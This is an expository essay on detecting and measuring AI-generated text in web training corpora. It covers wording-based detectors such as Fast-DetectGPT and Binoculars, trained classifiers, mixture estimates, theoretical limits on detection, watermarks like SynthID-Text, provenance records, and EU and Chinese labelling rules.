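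These classifiers favour one kind of generated text, but the experiment doesn't show that they favour it because a model wrote it. Nobody had people rewrite the same pages in the same style, and some of the rewritten pages may have become easier to learn from. However, Antoine Buteau's *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, a second-hand account, reports that some of the rewritten formats that train models best get lower educational scores than before the rewrite, perhaps because a table doesn't look like educational prose.

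A judge trained on generated text may also become biased toward it. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found a similar effect in search. The retrieval model Contriever strongly favored human passages after training on human text, but favored generated ones after training on a generated version of the same collection.

### Chosen text and found text

Supporters of removal can fairly reply that the experiments with synthetic data were more controlled than a web crawl. Niklaus and colleagues chose the source pages, the instructions and the model, and knew which half of the mixture was generated. They always started from an existing document instead of sampling repeatedly from one fixed prompt. None of this holds for a page found in a crawl. Its publisher may have wanted a better explanation or just more pages, and a page written from a one-line prompt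 is closer to the textbook chapters that did badly than to the rewritten pages that did well.

Data on where generated text appears gives this reply some support. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by how well other sites link to them. In August 2026, generated or AI-edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected. The two least connected groups accounted for almost four fifths of the growth in such text since late 2021. But a page with few links isn't necessarily bad. These groups include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a city council in Zurich, whose pages may be accurate whether or not a chatbot helped write them.

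Defenders of the quality view can answer that choosing and checking are judgements of quality, which a developer could also apply to pages found on the web. The strength of this answer depends on how well the checks work. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) lists verification among the remedies for flawed synthetic data. Verification is straightforward for a maths problem with a known answer, but a classifier that rewards educational style does not check facts, and scoring pages one at a time misses errors that many of them share.

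Even a developer who is happy to train on generated text may need to know how much of it there is. Suppose the developer follows Kang and colleagues and adds rewritten text until it makes up 30% of the corpus. If 24% of the crawled documents are already generated or AI-edited, and all documents are the same length, the total share of generated or AI-edited text is about 47%.

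## The case for recognising model text from its words alone

Generated text in a crawl has to be found before it can be measured or removed, and the simplest evidence to use is its wording. A detector that needs only the words works on pages already in an archive and, unlike a watermark, requires no help from the company whose model produced them.

People who favour this approach believe that models and people choose words differently. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model learns from many people's writing and so leans towards the word most of them would have put next, while one person writes with a particular meaning and intention, which often call for a less likely word. Some readers seem to notice the difference. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) cites research in which people very familiar with AI writing reliably recognised it from quirks of vocabulary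 and structure, without any training.

### How predictable the words are

Low perplexity on its own is poor evidence that a model wrote a text. The US Constitution appears many times in training data, so a model can predict nearly every word of it. Stock phrases also lower perplexity. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a human-written sentence beginning "We propose an efficient framework". People and models both use such phrases constantly, so averaging over the whole sentence obscures the few words that might show which of them wrote it. Writers with a small vocabulary also get low perplexity. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, ran seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than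 half, and the essays that all seven flagged had markedly lower perplexity than the rest.

Generated text can also have high perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector scores the answer without the request, so it assigns a very low probability to a capybara studying black holes. The answer's perplexity was well above the average for human writing.

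Newer detectors therefore compare each word with the other words that could have stood in the same place. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model reads "President" and gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. Fast-DetectGPT adds up the log-probabilities of the words that the text actually contains. It subtracts the total to expect if someone had drawn every word at random from the model's predictions, and divides by the standard deviation of that total:

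$$d = \frac{\sum_j \ln p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four words at every position. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1, −2, −3 and −3. A random draw averages −1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.83, so 100 draws total −175 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3. A writer who uses the most likely word 50 times, the second 25 times and the other two a combined 25 times also totals −175, so *d* is 0. A writer who uses the most likely word 62 times, the second 26 times and the other two a combined 12 times totals −150. That is 25 above the average, or about 3 standard deviations, so *d* is 3. Bao and colleagues found values near 0 for human text and typically around 3 for generated text.

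The method depends on generated text favouring likely words more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. In the example, a model that picked words exactly in proportion to its probabilities would use the three words 50, 25 and 25 times, and a detector running the same model would score its text 0, like the human's. Generated text usually scores higher, for instance because the software discards unlikely candidates before it chooses.

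An earlier detector, DetectGPT, rewrote each passage about a hundred times and scored every version. Fast-DetectGPT was 340 times faster and raised the area under the ROC curve on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 from 72% to 93%. Bao and colleagues also tested the two parts of its formula separately on text from five older open models. The likelihood of the words alone gave an area of 86.8%, and the uncertainty of the model's predictions alone was no better than guessing. Combining them in Fast-DetectGPT gave 98.9%.

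Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, makes a similar correction with two closely related models. Its default pair is Falcon-7B, here *F*, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, here *I*. The score is a ratio:

$$B = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p_I(x_i)}{-\sum_i \sum_v p_F(v)\,\ln p_I(v)}$$

The probabilities at each position *i* depend on the preceding text, and *v* runs over every token that could come next. The top line is the log-perplexity of the text under *I*, before dividing by the text's length. The bottom line, the log cross-perplexity, is the average surprisal under *I* if *F* had generated each token.

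In another example with invented numbers, a single position has three possible words. *F* gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and *I* gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In base-2 logarithms, the surprises under *I* are 2, 1 and 2, so the cross-perplexity term is ½·2 + ¼·1 + ¼·2 = 1.75. If the text uses the first word, the ratio is 2/1.75, or 1.14. If it uses the second, the ratio is 1/1.75, or 0.57. For a whole text, the program sums the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

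Human writing scores about 1 on average, and Hans and colleagues flagged anything below 0.901. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3. The passage was odd, but a second model continuing it would have produced even more surprising words.

In 2023, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any examples of it. Researchers now substitute newer pairs of models, and *SPADE* (2026) describes running both detectors with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models as well as Falcon. Binoculars has not always been as accurate since. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites a macro-F1 score of only 55.9 for it on stories by five recent models. Macro-F1 gives the human and generated classes equal weight, and a perfect detector scores 100.

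The ratio doesn't solve the problem of famous texts either. The Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven well-known texts that Hans and colleagues tried were classified as machine-written. They say this may suit a plagiarism checker but could be undesirable when cleaning a training corpus. A developer could protect famous documents with a list of exceptions, but licences, legal notices and other boilerplate would be much harder to list.

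Guo and colleagues reduce the influence of stock phrases by scoring only the least predictable words in each text. In one test on news articles, the words at low-probability positions were 9.7 times as probable in generated text as in human text, compared with 1.4 times at high-probability positions. Scoring only these words strengthens the signal but makes the result noisier, because the sample is smaller.

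### Learning from labelled examples

A supervised classifier learns whatever separates human from generated text in a set of labelled examples, without starting from a theory of how models write. OpenAI released such a detector for its GPT-2 model in 2019. The main drawback, as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, is that the detector must be retrained for each new language model. OpenAI trained its next public classifier, released in 2023, on the output of 34 models, according to Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. OpenAI later withdrew that classifier.

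A classifier trained on human recipes and generated essays may only learn to recognise recipes. Developers therefore pair each human text with a generated one on the same subject. For *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) collected 12,000 abstracts, product reviews, news articles and answers. They had seven models write 504,000 counterparts of similar length, using six kinds of instruction. They deleted giveaways such as an opening "Certainly!", bullet points and placeholders like "[your name]", so that the classifiers had to learn from the prose.

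The classifiers were nearly perfect on text made the same way as their training examples and substantially worse on text from new instructions, models or subjects. Xia and colleagues looked for a cause among 80 linguistic features. Verb tense, pronouns and passive constructions each explained part of the drop in performance in some settings, but no feature explained it in all of them.

Even with pairing, a few thousand human texts contain few of the unusual ones that a classifier will wrongly flag, so its developer has to search for them. In hard-negative mining, the developer runs a first version of the classifier over a large body of text that people certainly wrote, such as pages crawled before chatbots existed. Every page it flags is a false positive, which the developer adds to the training set as a human example, often with a generated counterpart on the same subject. The developer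 then retrains the classifier and repeats the search. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 10,000 of ten million old pages, and those 10,000 are more useful for correcting its errors than the other 9.99 million. But old pages contain nothing about recent subjects and none of the habits that people have since picked up from chatbots, so mining them cannot correct errors on new human writing.

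Classifiers trained on a large scale do very well on standard tests. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called ProseLens on about 842,000 web documents. On 19 test sets of documents that were either wholly human or wholly generated, it caught 98.9% of the generated documents and flagged 0.7% of the human ones. The training labels came from Pangram, a commercial detector, so ProseLens partly learned to imitate Pangram, including its mistakes. But most of the test sets came from other researchers, so the result measures more than ProseLens's agreement with Pangram.

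Thai and colleagues developed EditLens, which predicts how much AI editing a text contains instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They measured how similar model-edited versions of human texts were to the originals, and checked these similarity measures against human judgements. They then trained a regression model, which outputs a number, to predict the amount of editing from the edited text alone. Shan and colleagues treat texts with EditLens scores below 0.16 as human, those above 0.63 as generated and everything between as edited.

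A program can estimate how far AI editing has changed a text without access to the original draft, because such editing leaves regular traces. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in edited text as in human text, and "consequently" almost 21 times as often. Their set of 14 stylistic measures missed such words, but EditLens takes the text itself as input and can learn them. An EditLens score of 0.3 is an estimate of how strongly a text resembles edited examples, and doesn't mean that a model wrote 30% of the words.

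*MixDetect* separates how much of a text was edited from how heavily it was edited, and builds its training labels word by word. A program aligns the draft with the edited version. Unchanged words get 0, inserted words get 1, and a replacement gets a higher value the more its meaning in context differs from the original word's. *MixDetect* reports that averages of its word scores rank texts much as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. Both learned from the same collection of edited texts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had learned from different ones. A graded score lets the developer of a filter set the cut-off high enough to keep lightly edited pages.

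### Organisation and ideas

Words are easy to change, so some researchers have looked for evidence in a text's content and arrangement. Madler collected 2,250 blog posts that businesses had published before ChatGPT, wrote a brief for each with a model's help, and gave the briefs to five recent models, which generated 11,250 posts on matching subjects.

A language model then compared human and generated posts and proposed questions on which they differed, such as whether a post states its thesis before the first section. After Madler removed vague, duplicate and unreliable questions, 203 remained, 176 about structure and 27 about style. Another model answered every question for every post. A standard classifier, built from decision trees, learned to tell the two groups apart from these answers alone.

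The 176 structural questions gave a macro-F1 of 97.0 on posts from companies absent from the classifier's training data, and nine of them alone gave 90.1. The generated posts tended to open with their thesis and plan, contrast a modern method with an outdated one, and restate the thesis at the end. Human posts referred more often to specific dates and varied more in form. People wrote 146 of the 148 posts with the rarest structures, although there were five times as many generated posts as human ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, generated pages would add much less variety to a corpus than the same number of human pages.

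Ordinary classifiers that read the words scored a perfect 100 on the same unedited posts, so the reason to use structure is that it may be harder to disguise. After the five models had reworded their own posts, the structural score was still 96.1. However, the study covers only one genre, and Madler works for a company, Sitefire, that both people who checked the automatic answers also have ties to. Business bloggers who have read many chatbot posts may now write in the same tidy form, but the study could not detect this because all its human examples predate ChatGPT.

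The amount of computation is a more immediate obstacle for a web corpus. Madler's procedure calls a language model 11 times for each post. At that rate, the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot would take about 24 billion calls.

IdeaLens tries to identify the source of a document's ideas rather than of its prose. A language model reduces each document to an outline that gives each item a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description. For the training documents, a model also paraphrases the outline to remove the author's phrasing. A classifier then learns to predict Pangram's label for the whole document from the outline. That label concerns who wrote the words, which the classifier cannot see, so it has to rely on the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues gave ProseLens the same documents, labels and underlying model, so any difference in behaviour between the two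 comes from the outlines.

IdeaLens and ProseLens were tested on documents that a model wrote from human plans of varying detail. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents when the plan gave only a topic, but 6.8% when the plan was a full outline. ProseLens still flagged 86.5% of the documents written from full outlines. In the reverse test, people wrote 50 stories from outlines of model-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these, and ProseLens flagged none.

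IdeaLens works on outlines, but it relies mostly on what the items describe and hardly at all on their order. Shuffling the items left the area under the ROC curve at 99.3%, whereas the role labels without the content gave only 60.1%. For example, a human camera review mentions that the battery hatch can't be opened while the camera is on a tripod, whereas a generated loudspeaker review praises "premium audio fidelity", which could apply to almost any loudspeaker.

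Which detector a developer should prefer therefore depends on the harm they want to prevent. Someone worried about vague and repetitive content would want to catch generated ideas, and might keep a page that a model wrote from a detailed human plan. A linguist studying how people phrase things would have to drop that page. The choice may not depend on price. Preparing a million training documents for IdeaLens cost about $66,400, or nearly 7 cents each, but the finished classifier also works on raw text. On raw text, it caught 96.1% of wholly generated documents at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but it missed nearly all of the stories that people had written from generated outlines.

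### Measuring a corpus without labelling documents

A developer who only needs to know how much of a corpus is generated does not have to judge individual documents. Liang treats the corpus as a mixture in which a share α of the sentences is generated. Each word should then appear at a rate between its rate in human sentences and its rate in generated ones, and the developer can estimate α from where the observed rate falls between the two.

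Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 21 of every 1,000 generated sentences and 5 of every 1,000 sentences in the corpus. The corpus rate is 4 per 1,000 above the human rate, and the generated rate is 20 per 1,000 above it, so the generated share of the corpus, α, is 4/20, or 20%. In a corpus of 100,000 sentences, the word would appear about 500 times, and chance would typically shift the estimate of α by about one percentage point. The word is almost useless for finding the generated sentences, however, because 979 of every 1,000 generated sentences don't contain it.

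In practice the method uses many words at once. The researcher first measures word frequencies in text that people wrote before ChatGPT and in text that a model produced for the same purpose. These give each sentence *s* a probability *P*(*s*) of coming from the human source and *Q*(*s*) of coming from the model. The estimate is the α that makes the whole corpus most probable:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\big[(1-\alpha)P(s_i)+\alpha Q(s_i)\big]$$

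Liang tested word-based estimates of the share of generated text on peer reviews from machine-learning conferences, mixing old human reviews with generated ones in known proportions. The estimates had an error of less than 2.4%. Two detectors, RADAR and DetectGPT, gave almost the same estimate whatever the true proportion was. Adjectives worked better than adverbs, verbs or nouns. In real reviews for a 2024 conference, "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to occur in a sentence as in earlier reviews, and "commendable" 9.8 times. The estimated share of generated text was close to zero for conferences before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. Reviews for *Nature* journals showed no significant rise.

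The method's weak point is its baseline of human writing. If people pick up words such as "meticulous" from chatbots, the method counts their sentences as model-generated. It also needs a baseline for each kind of writing, which is easy to build for peer reviews but much harder for a web crawl that mixes thousands of genres.

A mixture estimate gives α, the share of text that is model-generated, but doesn't identify which pages to delete. A filter's precision depends on this share. A developer could also estimate α separately for groups of websites, then run a more compute-intensive detector only on the groups where α is high.

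### What theory allows

All these methods depend on a difference between human and generated text that better models might erase. Sadasivan and colleagues formalised this worry in a theorem about the total variation distance (TV) between the two. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a generated text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if people and models write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

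The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its sensitivity can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The area under the highest ROC curve that obeys this limit gives the bound for any detector:

$$\text{area} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible area | Highest possible sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 11% |
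| 0.2 | 68% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 91% |

The last column is more useful for judging a filter. At a TV of 0.5, the area could still seem fairly high, but a filter that keeps 99% of human pages would miss about half of the generated ones.

The theorem doesn't give the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it falls as models improve, and they offer two small experiments as evidence. Larger networks came closer to an artificial language whose probabilities were known exactly, and larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to web text. In the second experiment, they had to sort all tokens into five groups to make the estimate feasible, which hides most differences in wording. The assumption is also less natural for chatbots than for GPT-2, because developers fine-tune chatbots to give answers that people prefer, which can make their writing less like the average web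 page.

The gap between a detector's sensitivity and its false-positive rate can't exceed TV, so results from current detectors give a lower bound on TV. ProseLens had a gap of 98.2 percentage points on wholly human and wholly generated documents, so TV was at least about 0.98 on those tests. The theorem therefore places almost no limit on detecting ordinary, unaltered chatbot text in 2026. The bound could become tight if future models imitate people more closely or if someone rewrites the output to hide its origin.

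Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that detection must fail when TV is small. They argue that small differences add up. If a habit appears in 45% of people's sentences and 55% of a model's, TV for a single sentence is 0.1, and one sentence gives almost no evidence of its author. With 100 independent sentences from the same source, a detector that checks whether the habit appears in more than half of them is wrong about 16% of the time. The error rate falls to about 0.1% with 900 sentences.

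The total variation (TV) distance between *n* independent samples of human text and *n* of generated text generally approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the amount of text needed. Chakraborty and colleagues found the expected trend in experiments with models up to Llama 2. One simple classifier's area under the ROC curve rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one.

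Sentences on one page are not independent, because they share a subject and a style. A second theorem accounts for this dependence and shows that detection then needs more text but remains possible as long as the two sources differ at all.

The two papers are compatible. The bound applies to whatever unit the detector judges, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that a larger unit has a larger TV. Their example is a social media account with many posts, all by a person or all by a bot. Corpus filtering benefits less from this, because most decisions concern one page of fixed length. The developer could pool all the pages on a website, but people and models may both have written for it. Pooling the entire corpus leads to mixture estimation, which can measure a small difference accurately but doesn't identify the pages it came from.

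If TV were zero, no filter could work, but none would be needed, because generated pages would have the same content as human pages, with the same errors at the same rates. A TV slightly above zero is a bigger problem. Suppose a model writes just as people do except on one page in 1,000, where it always repeats the same false claim about an obscure subject. TV would be at most 0.001, so a general detector could do hardly better than chance, but the next model trained on those pages could still learn the false claim.

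## The case for marking text where it is generated

The detectors described so far rely on accidental differences between human and model writing, which may shrink as models improve. A company that runs a model can create a difference on purpose by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that anyone with the right key can test for later. The company or a publisher can also keep a provenance record, information outside the words, such as a date or a signed label, that shows where the text came from.

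People who favour marking would rather record a text's origin when it is generated than guess it afterwards. The detection limit proved by Sadasivan and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies to detectors that have only the text. A watermark can be easy to find for someone who also has the key, even if the text looks entirely human to everyone else.

### An idea from machine translation

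*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) proposed marking machine translations so that developers could recognise their own systems' output and leave it out of the next training set. Venugopal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, worried that translation systems were learning from web pages that the same systems had translated. To see how common such pages were, they searched a collection of bilingual pages for the code of plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the Tagalog–English material, 44.5% of the Hindi–English and 41.9% of the Galician–English.

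The translation system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence. A secret hash function turned each candidate into a fixed but random-looking string of zeros and ones, and the system picked a good translation with a high share of ones. Ordinary text produces about as many ones as zeros, so a document with far more ones than zeros probably came from the system.

For French, the method caught 85% of the watermarked text and lowered the score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, by 0.2 points. But changing a single word altered all of a sentence's bits. Hashing runs of three to five words limited the damage from editing but lowered the share caught to 77%. Venugopal and colleagues set their threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%, which would delete tens of millions of human pages from a modern crawl.

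### Green lists

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) moved the choice from whole sentences to single tokens. Before the model generates each token, the software hashes the previous one and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds that the next token is green by *e*^δ.

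With δ = 2, the odds of a green word over a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If the two words each had a probability of 50%, the green one rises to 88%. But a red word with a probability of 99.9% keeps at least 99.3%, so the model can still write "Obama" after "Barack" even when "Obama" is red. The watermark therefore comes mostly from places where several words would fit.

A detector that knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild every list and count the green tokens without running the model. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

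$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is its standard deviation. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary and the passage has 36 tokens. A person who didn't know the lists would use about 9 green tokens, but the model used 28. The excess of 19, divided by a standard deviation of 2.6, gives a *z* of about 7.3. The chance that a human passage of that length would contain at least 28 green tokens is about 1 in 20 billion.

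Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with a *z*-score above 4. In a test with a small model, OPT-1.3B, and a green list of half the vocabulary, 98.4% of 200-token passages exceeded that threshold. The rest were typically passages in which the model was reproducing memorized human text and had few choices for the next token.

Watermarks are attractive for filtering a corpus mainly because their false-positive rate can be calculated. About 3 in 100,000 human texts have a *z* above 4, whatever their subject or their author's native language. The developer of a trained classifier can only measure its false-positive rate on test texts and hope that the web resembles them.

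The arithmetic assumes that each token is drawn independently, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a page that uses the full name fifty times gets fifty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each word pair only once per text, but that doesn't help with boilerplate repeated across pages. A cookie notice that happens to be rich in green tokens will raise the score of every page on which it appears, possibly millions.

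### SynthID-Text

A green list changes how often the model uses each word in a given context, and a strong one can make the text worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which keeps those frequencies unchanged on average. The secret key and the last four tokens determine a set of functions that each score every possible next token 0 or 1. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared under the second function, and so on until one token is left.

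Suppose the model gives "cold" and "chilly" a probability of 50% each, there is one round, and the key scores "cold" 1 and "chilly" 0. Half the time both draws are the same word, which wins by default. The other half of the time "cold" wins, so its overall chance is 75%. When different words come before, "chilly" gets the higher score just as often, so over many contexts each word still appears half the time.

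The detector recomputes the scores with the key and averages them over the text. Human text averages 0.5, while text with a one-round watermark averages 0.625 at choices like this one. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, though each round leaves less randomness in the model's choices and later rounds add less.

When the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the watermark disappears. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models, and models fine-tuned on human preferences, tend to be more certain. Progress in AI may therefore weaken watermarks, as critics worry it will weaken ordinary detectors, though for a different reason.

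Readers don't seem to notice the watermark. Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without it, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by no more than 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the watermark added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token. It somewhat reduces the variety between responses, which might matter to anyone worried about model collapse.

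Google made the tool open source in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024), and Anthropic now uses a version of it with its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses. A translation by Claude therefore carries the full watermark, even if a person wrote the original, while a human essay that Claude has proofread may carry too little to detect. A filter based on the mark would delete the translation and keep the essay. That suits a developer who cares about who chose the words, but it penalises writers who used a chatbot to put their own ideas into English.

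### A short passage on a long page

Many web pages mix human and generated passages, and the human text makes the watermark harder to detect. A generated passage of 100 tokens with the same density of green as the 36-token example has about 78 green tokens, compared with 25 expected by chance, which gives a *z* of about 12. If the page also has 900 human tokens, the excess is still about 53, but the standard deviation for 1,000 tokens is 13.7, so *z* falls to about 3.9. With a threshold of 4, the detector would miss slightly more than half of such pages.

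Making the page ten times longer without adding watermarked text divides *z* by the square root of ten. A developer could lower the threshold, but even a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human-written pages. If a quarter of the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot contained generated or AI-edited text, the other 1.62 billion would be human-written, and the detector would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them. Each provider has its own key, so testing for ten providers would wrongly flag about 500,000.

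Searching for the passage works better than scoring the page as a whole. Suppose the detector flags a 1,000-token page only if at least one of its 901 overlapping 100-token stretches contains 60 or more green tokens. If every human-written page were that long and had no repeated text, the chance of even one false alarm in the entire crawl would be only about one in five. The watermarked passage, with about 78 green tokens, would almost always reach the threshold. The search does not help detect generated sentences scattered across a page.

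The watermarks now in use look much weaker than this example, which comes from an old model with plenty of freedom in its wording. OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026), textGrain detected about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages in some tests, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. On the crawl above, a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 16 million human-written pages.

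A stricter threshold would lower that number but let more generated text through. If textGrain's score behaves like a *z*-score, those results suggest that a threshold of 4 would catch only about half of the 400-token passages. On the same assumption, 100 watermarked tokens on a 1,000-token page would raise the page's score by less than 1, too little for any usable threshold to detect. Editing weakens the signal further, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

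### Traces in later models

A watermark can also reveal, after training, that a model's data included marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They fine-tuned an older Llama model on several versions of this dataset, with a green-list watermark on between 0% and 100% of the examples. Then they fed other watermarked text through the fine-tuned model and counted how often its next-token prediction was green.

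When 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, the model favoured green tokens so strongly that the probability of such a result by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. The tester had to see the model's predictions directly, but didn't need to know which watermarked texts the developer had used. If the tester could see only the model's answers, at least 10% of the data had to be watermarked. A second round of fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it.

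These tests can give false positives if run carelessly. A model may repeat green phrases from a watermarked prompt even if it never trained on watermarked text. Before Sander and colleagues excluded these repeated tokens, their answer-based test wrongly detected the watermark in clean models with near-total confidence.

The strength of the trace depends heavily on how many tokens of context determine the green list. With one token, the trace was overwhelming. With four tokens, even when all of the training text was watermarked, a result as strong as the typical one would arise by chance about once in 25 times. SynthID-Text also used four tokens in its published experiments. Sander and colleagues tested two other watermarks, so their result may not carry over exactly, but it gives little reason to expect strong traces from text marked with SynthID-Text.

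The effect also occurs in pretraining. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, with watermarked test questions added to the data. When the leak raised accuracy on one test, ARC-Easy, by 5%, they could detect it with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

Such a test comes too late for someone building a corpus and doesn't identify the pages responsible. It is more useful to a company that suspects a rival of distilling its model. If the rival's model produces tokens from the company's secret green lists unusually often, that would be hard to explain unless it was trained on text from the company's model, though that text could have come from ordinary web pages.

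### Records outside the words

Provenance records don't change a text's wording, so they work equally well for texts of any length. The best-developed kind is signed metadata. Under C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a program attaches a cryptographically signed note that records what made or processed the file. Anyone with suitable software can read the note without a secret key. Companies use C2PA mainly for images, audio and video (InfoQ, 2026).

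The standard does little for web text, because people usually paste a chatbot's answer into a page, which leaves behind any label attached to a file. Even when a label is included in the page, it rarely ends up in the corpus. Common Crawl stores each page as full HTML and as extracted text, and Pew Research Center notes that the text version leaves out all HTML code, where machine-readable labels usually are. A developer who starts from the HTML, as the FineWeb team did, could read the labels before extracting the text and store them with the document. Venugopal and colleagues did much the same when they searched pages for translation plug-ins.

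Publication dates are a simpler record, since a page published before November 30, 2022 cannot contain text from ChatGPT. But most pages don't have one. Pew sampled 490,000 English-language pages from 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, and only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl had a publication date in their HTML, so a rule based on dates would leave most pages undecided. Publishers also set the date themselves and can rewrite an old article without changing its date.

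The date of a crawl is better evidence, because the archive recorded it and the publisher can't alter it. Old snapshots can also help with some newer pages. If a page captured in 2026 has the same text as one captured in 2019, no recent chatbot wrote it, and developers could find such matches with the fingerprints they already compute for deduplication. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages in crawls from before ChatGPT, but a commercial version of the same tool flagged very few, so most of the pages Pew's detector flagged were probably false positives. In some languages, though, not all text from before 2022 was written by people, as the Tagalog pages of 2011 show. Neither crawl dates nor matches with old snapshots can show that a person wrote a page that was new last month.

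For new writing, a developer could accept anything from an allow-list of trusted publishers. The developer would then judge each source instead of each page, and the list would work only as well as the publishers' own controls. A list based on reputation would still let in some model text, because even the best-connected sites that Visokay and colleagues examined publish it. It would also exclude small sites that nobody has vetted.

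Buyers of fine-tuning data are in a stronger position because they can record the writing as it happens. Veselovsky and colleagues collected such a provenance record by logging their paid workers' keystrokes. Chatbot companies could do something similar by storing every answer and checking texts against the store. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this would mean keeping all users' conversations, with obvious risks to privacy.

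### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in machine-readable form. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* lists the main exceptions. The duty doesn't apply where a system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code. A voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, doesn't require a watermark on free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens. Existing systems have until the end of 2026 to comply, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026).

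These exceptions make sense for a transparency law, but they allow much of the text that ends up in training corpora to remain unmarked, including programs, short reviews and forum replies.

Under Article 50(4), anyone who publishes generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has a separate duty to disclose that it is artificial. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty. A notice in the body of the article could survive text extraction. However, the duty doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the topics covered don't automatically include ordinary marketing.

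China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, rely more on visible notices. Providers must put a notice in generated text or in the interface around it. They must also add a hidden label to the metadata of generated files, containing the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A notice in the interface is lost when a user copies only the answer, and the metadata has the same weakness as C2PA.

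### Who marks text and who can test it

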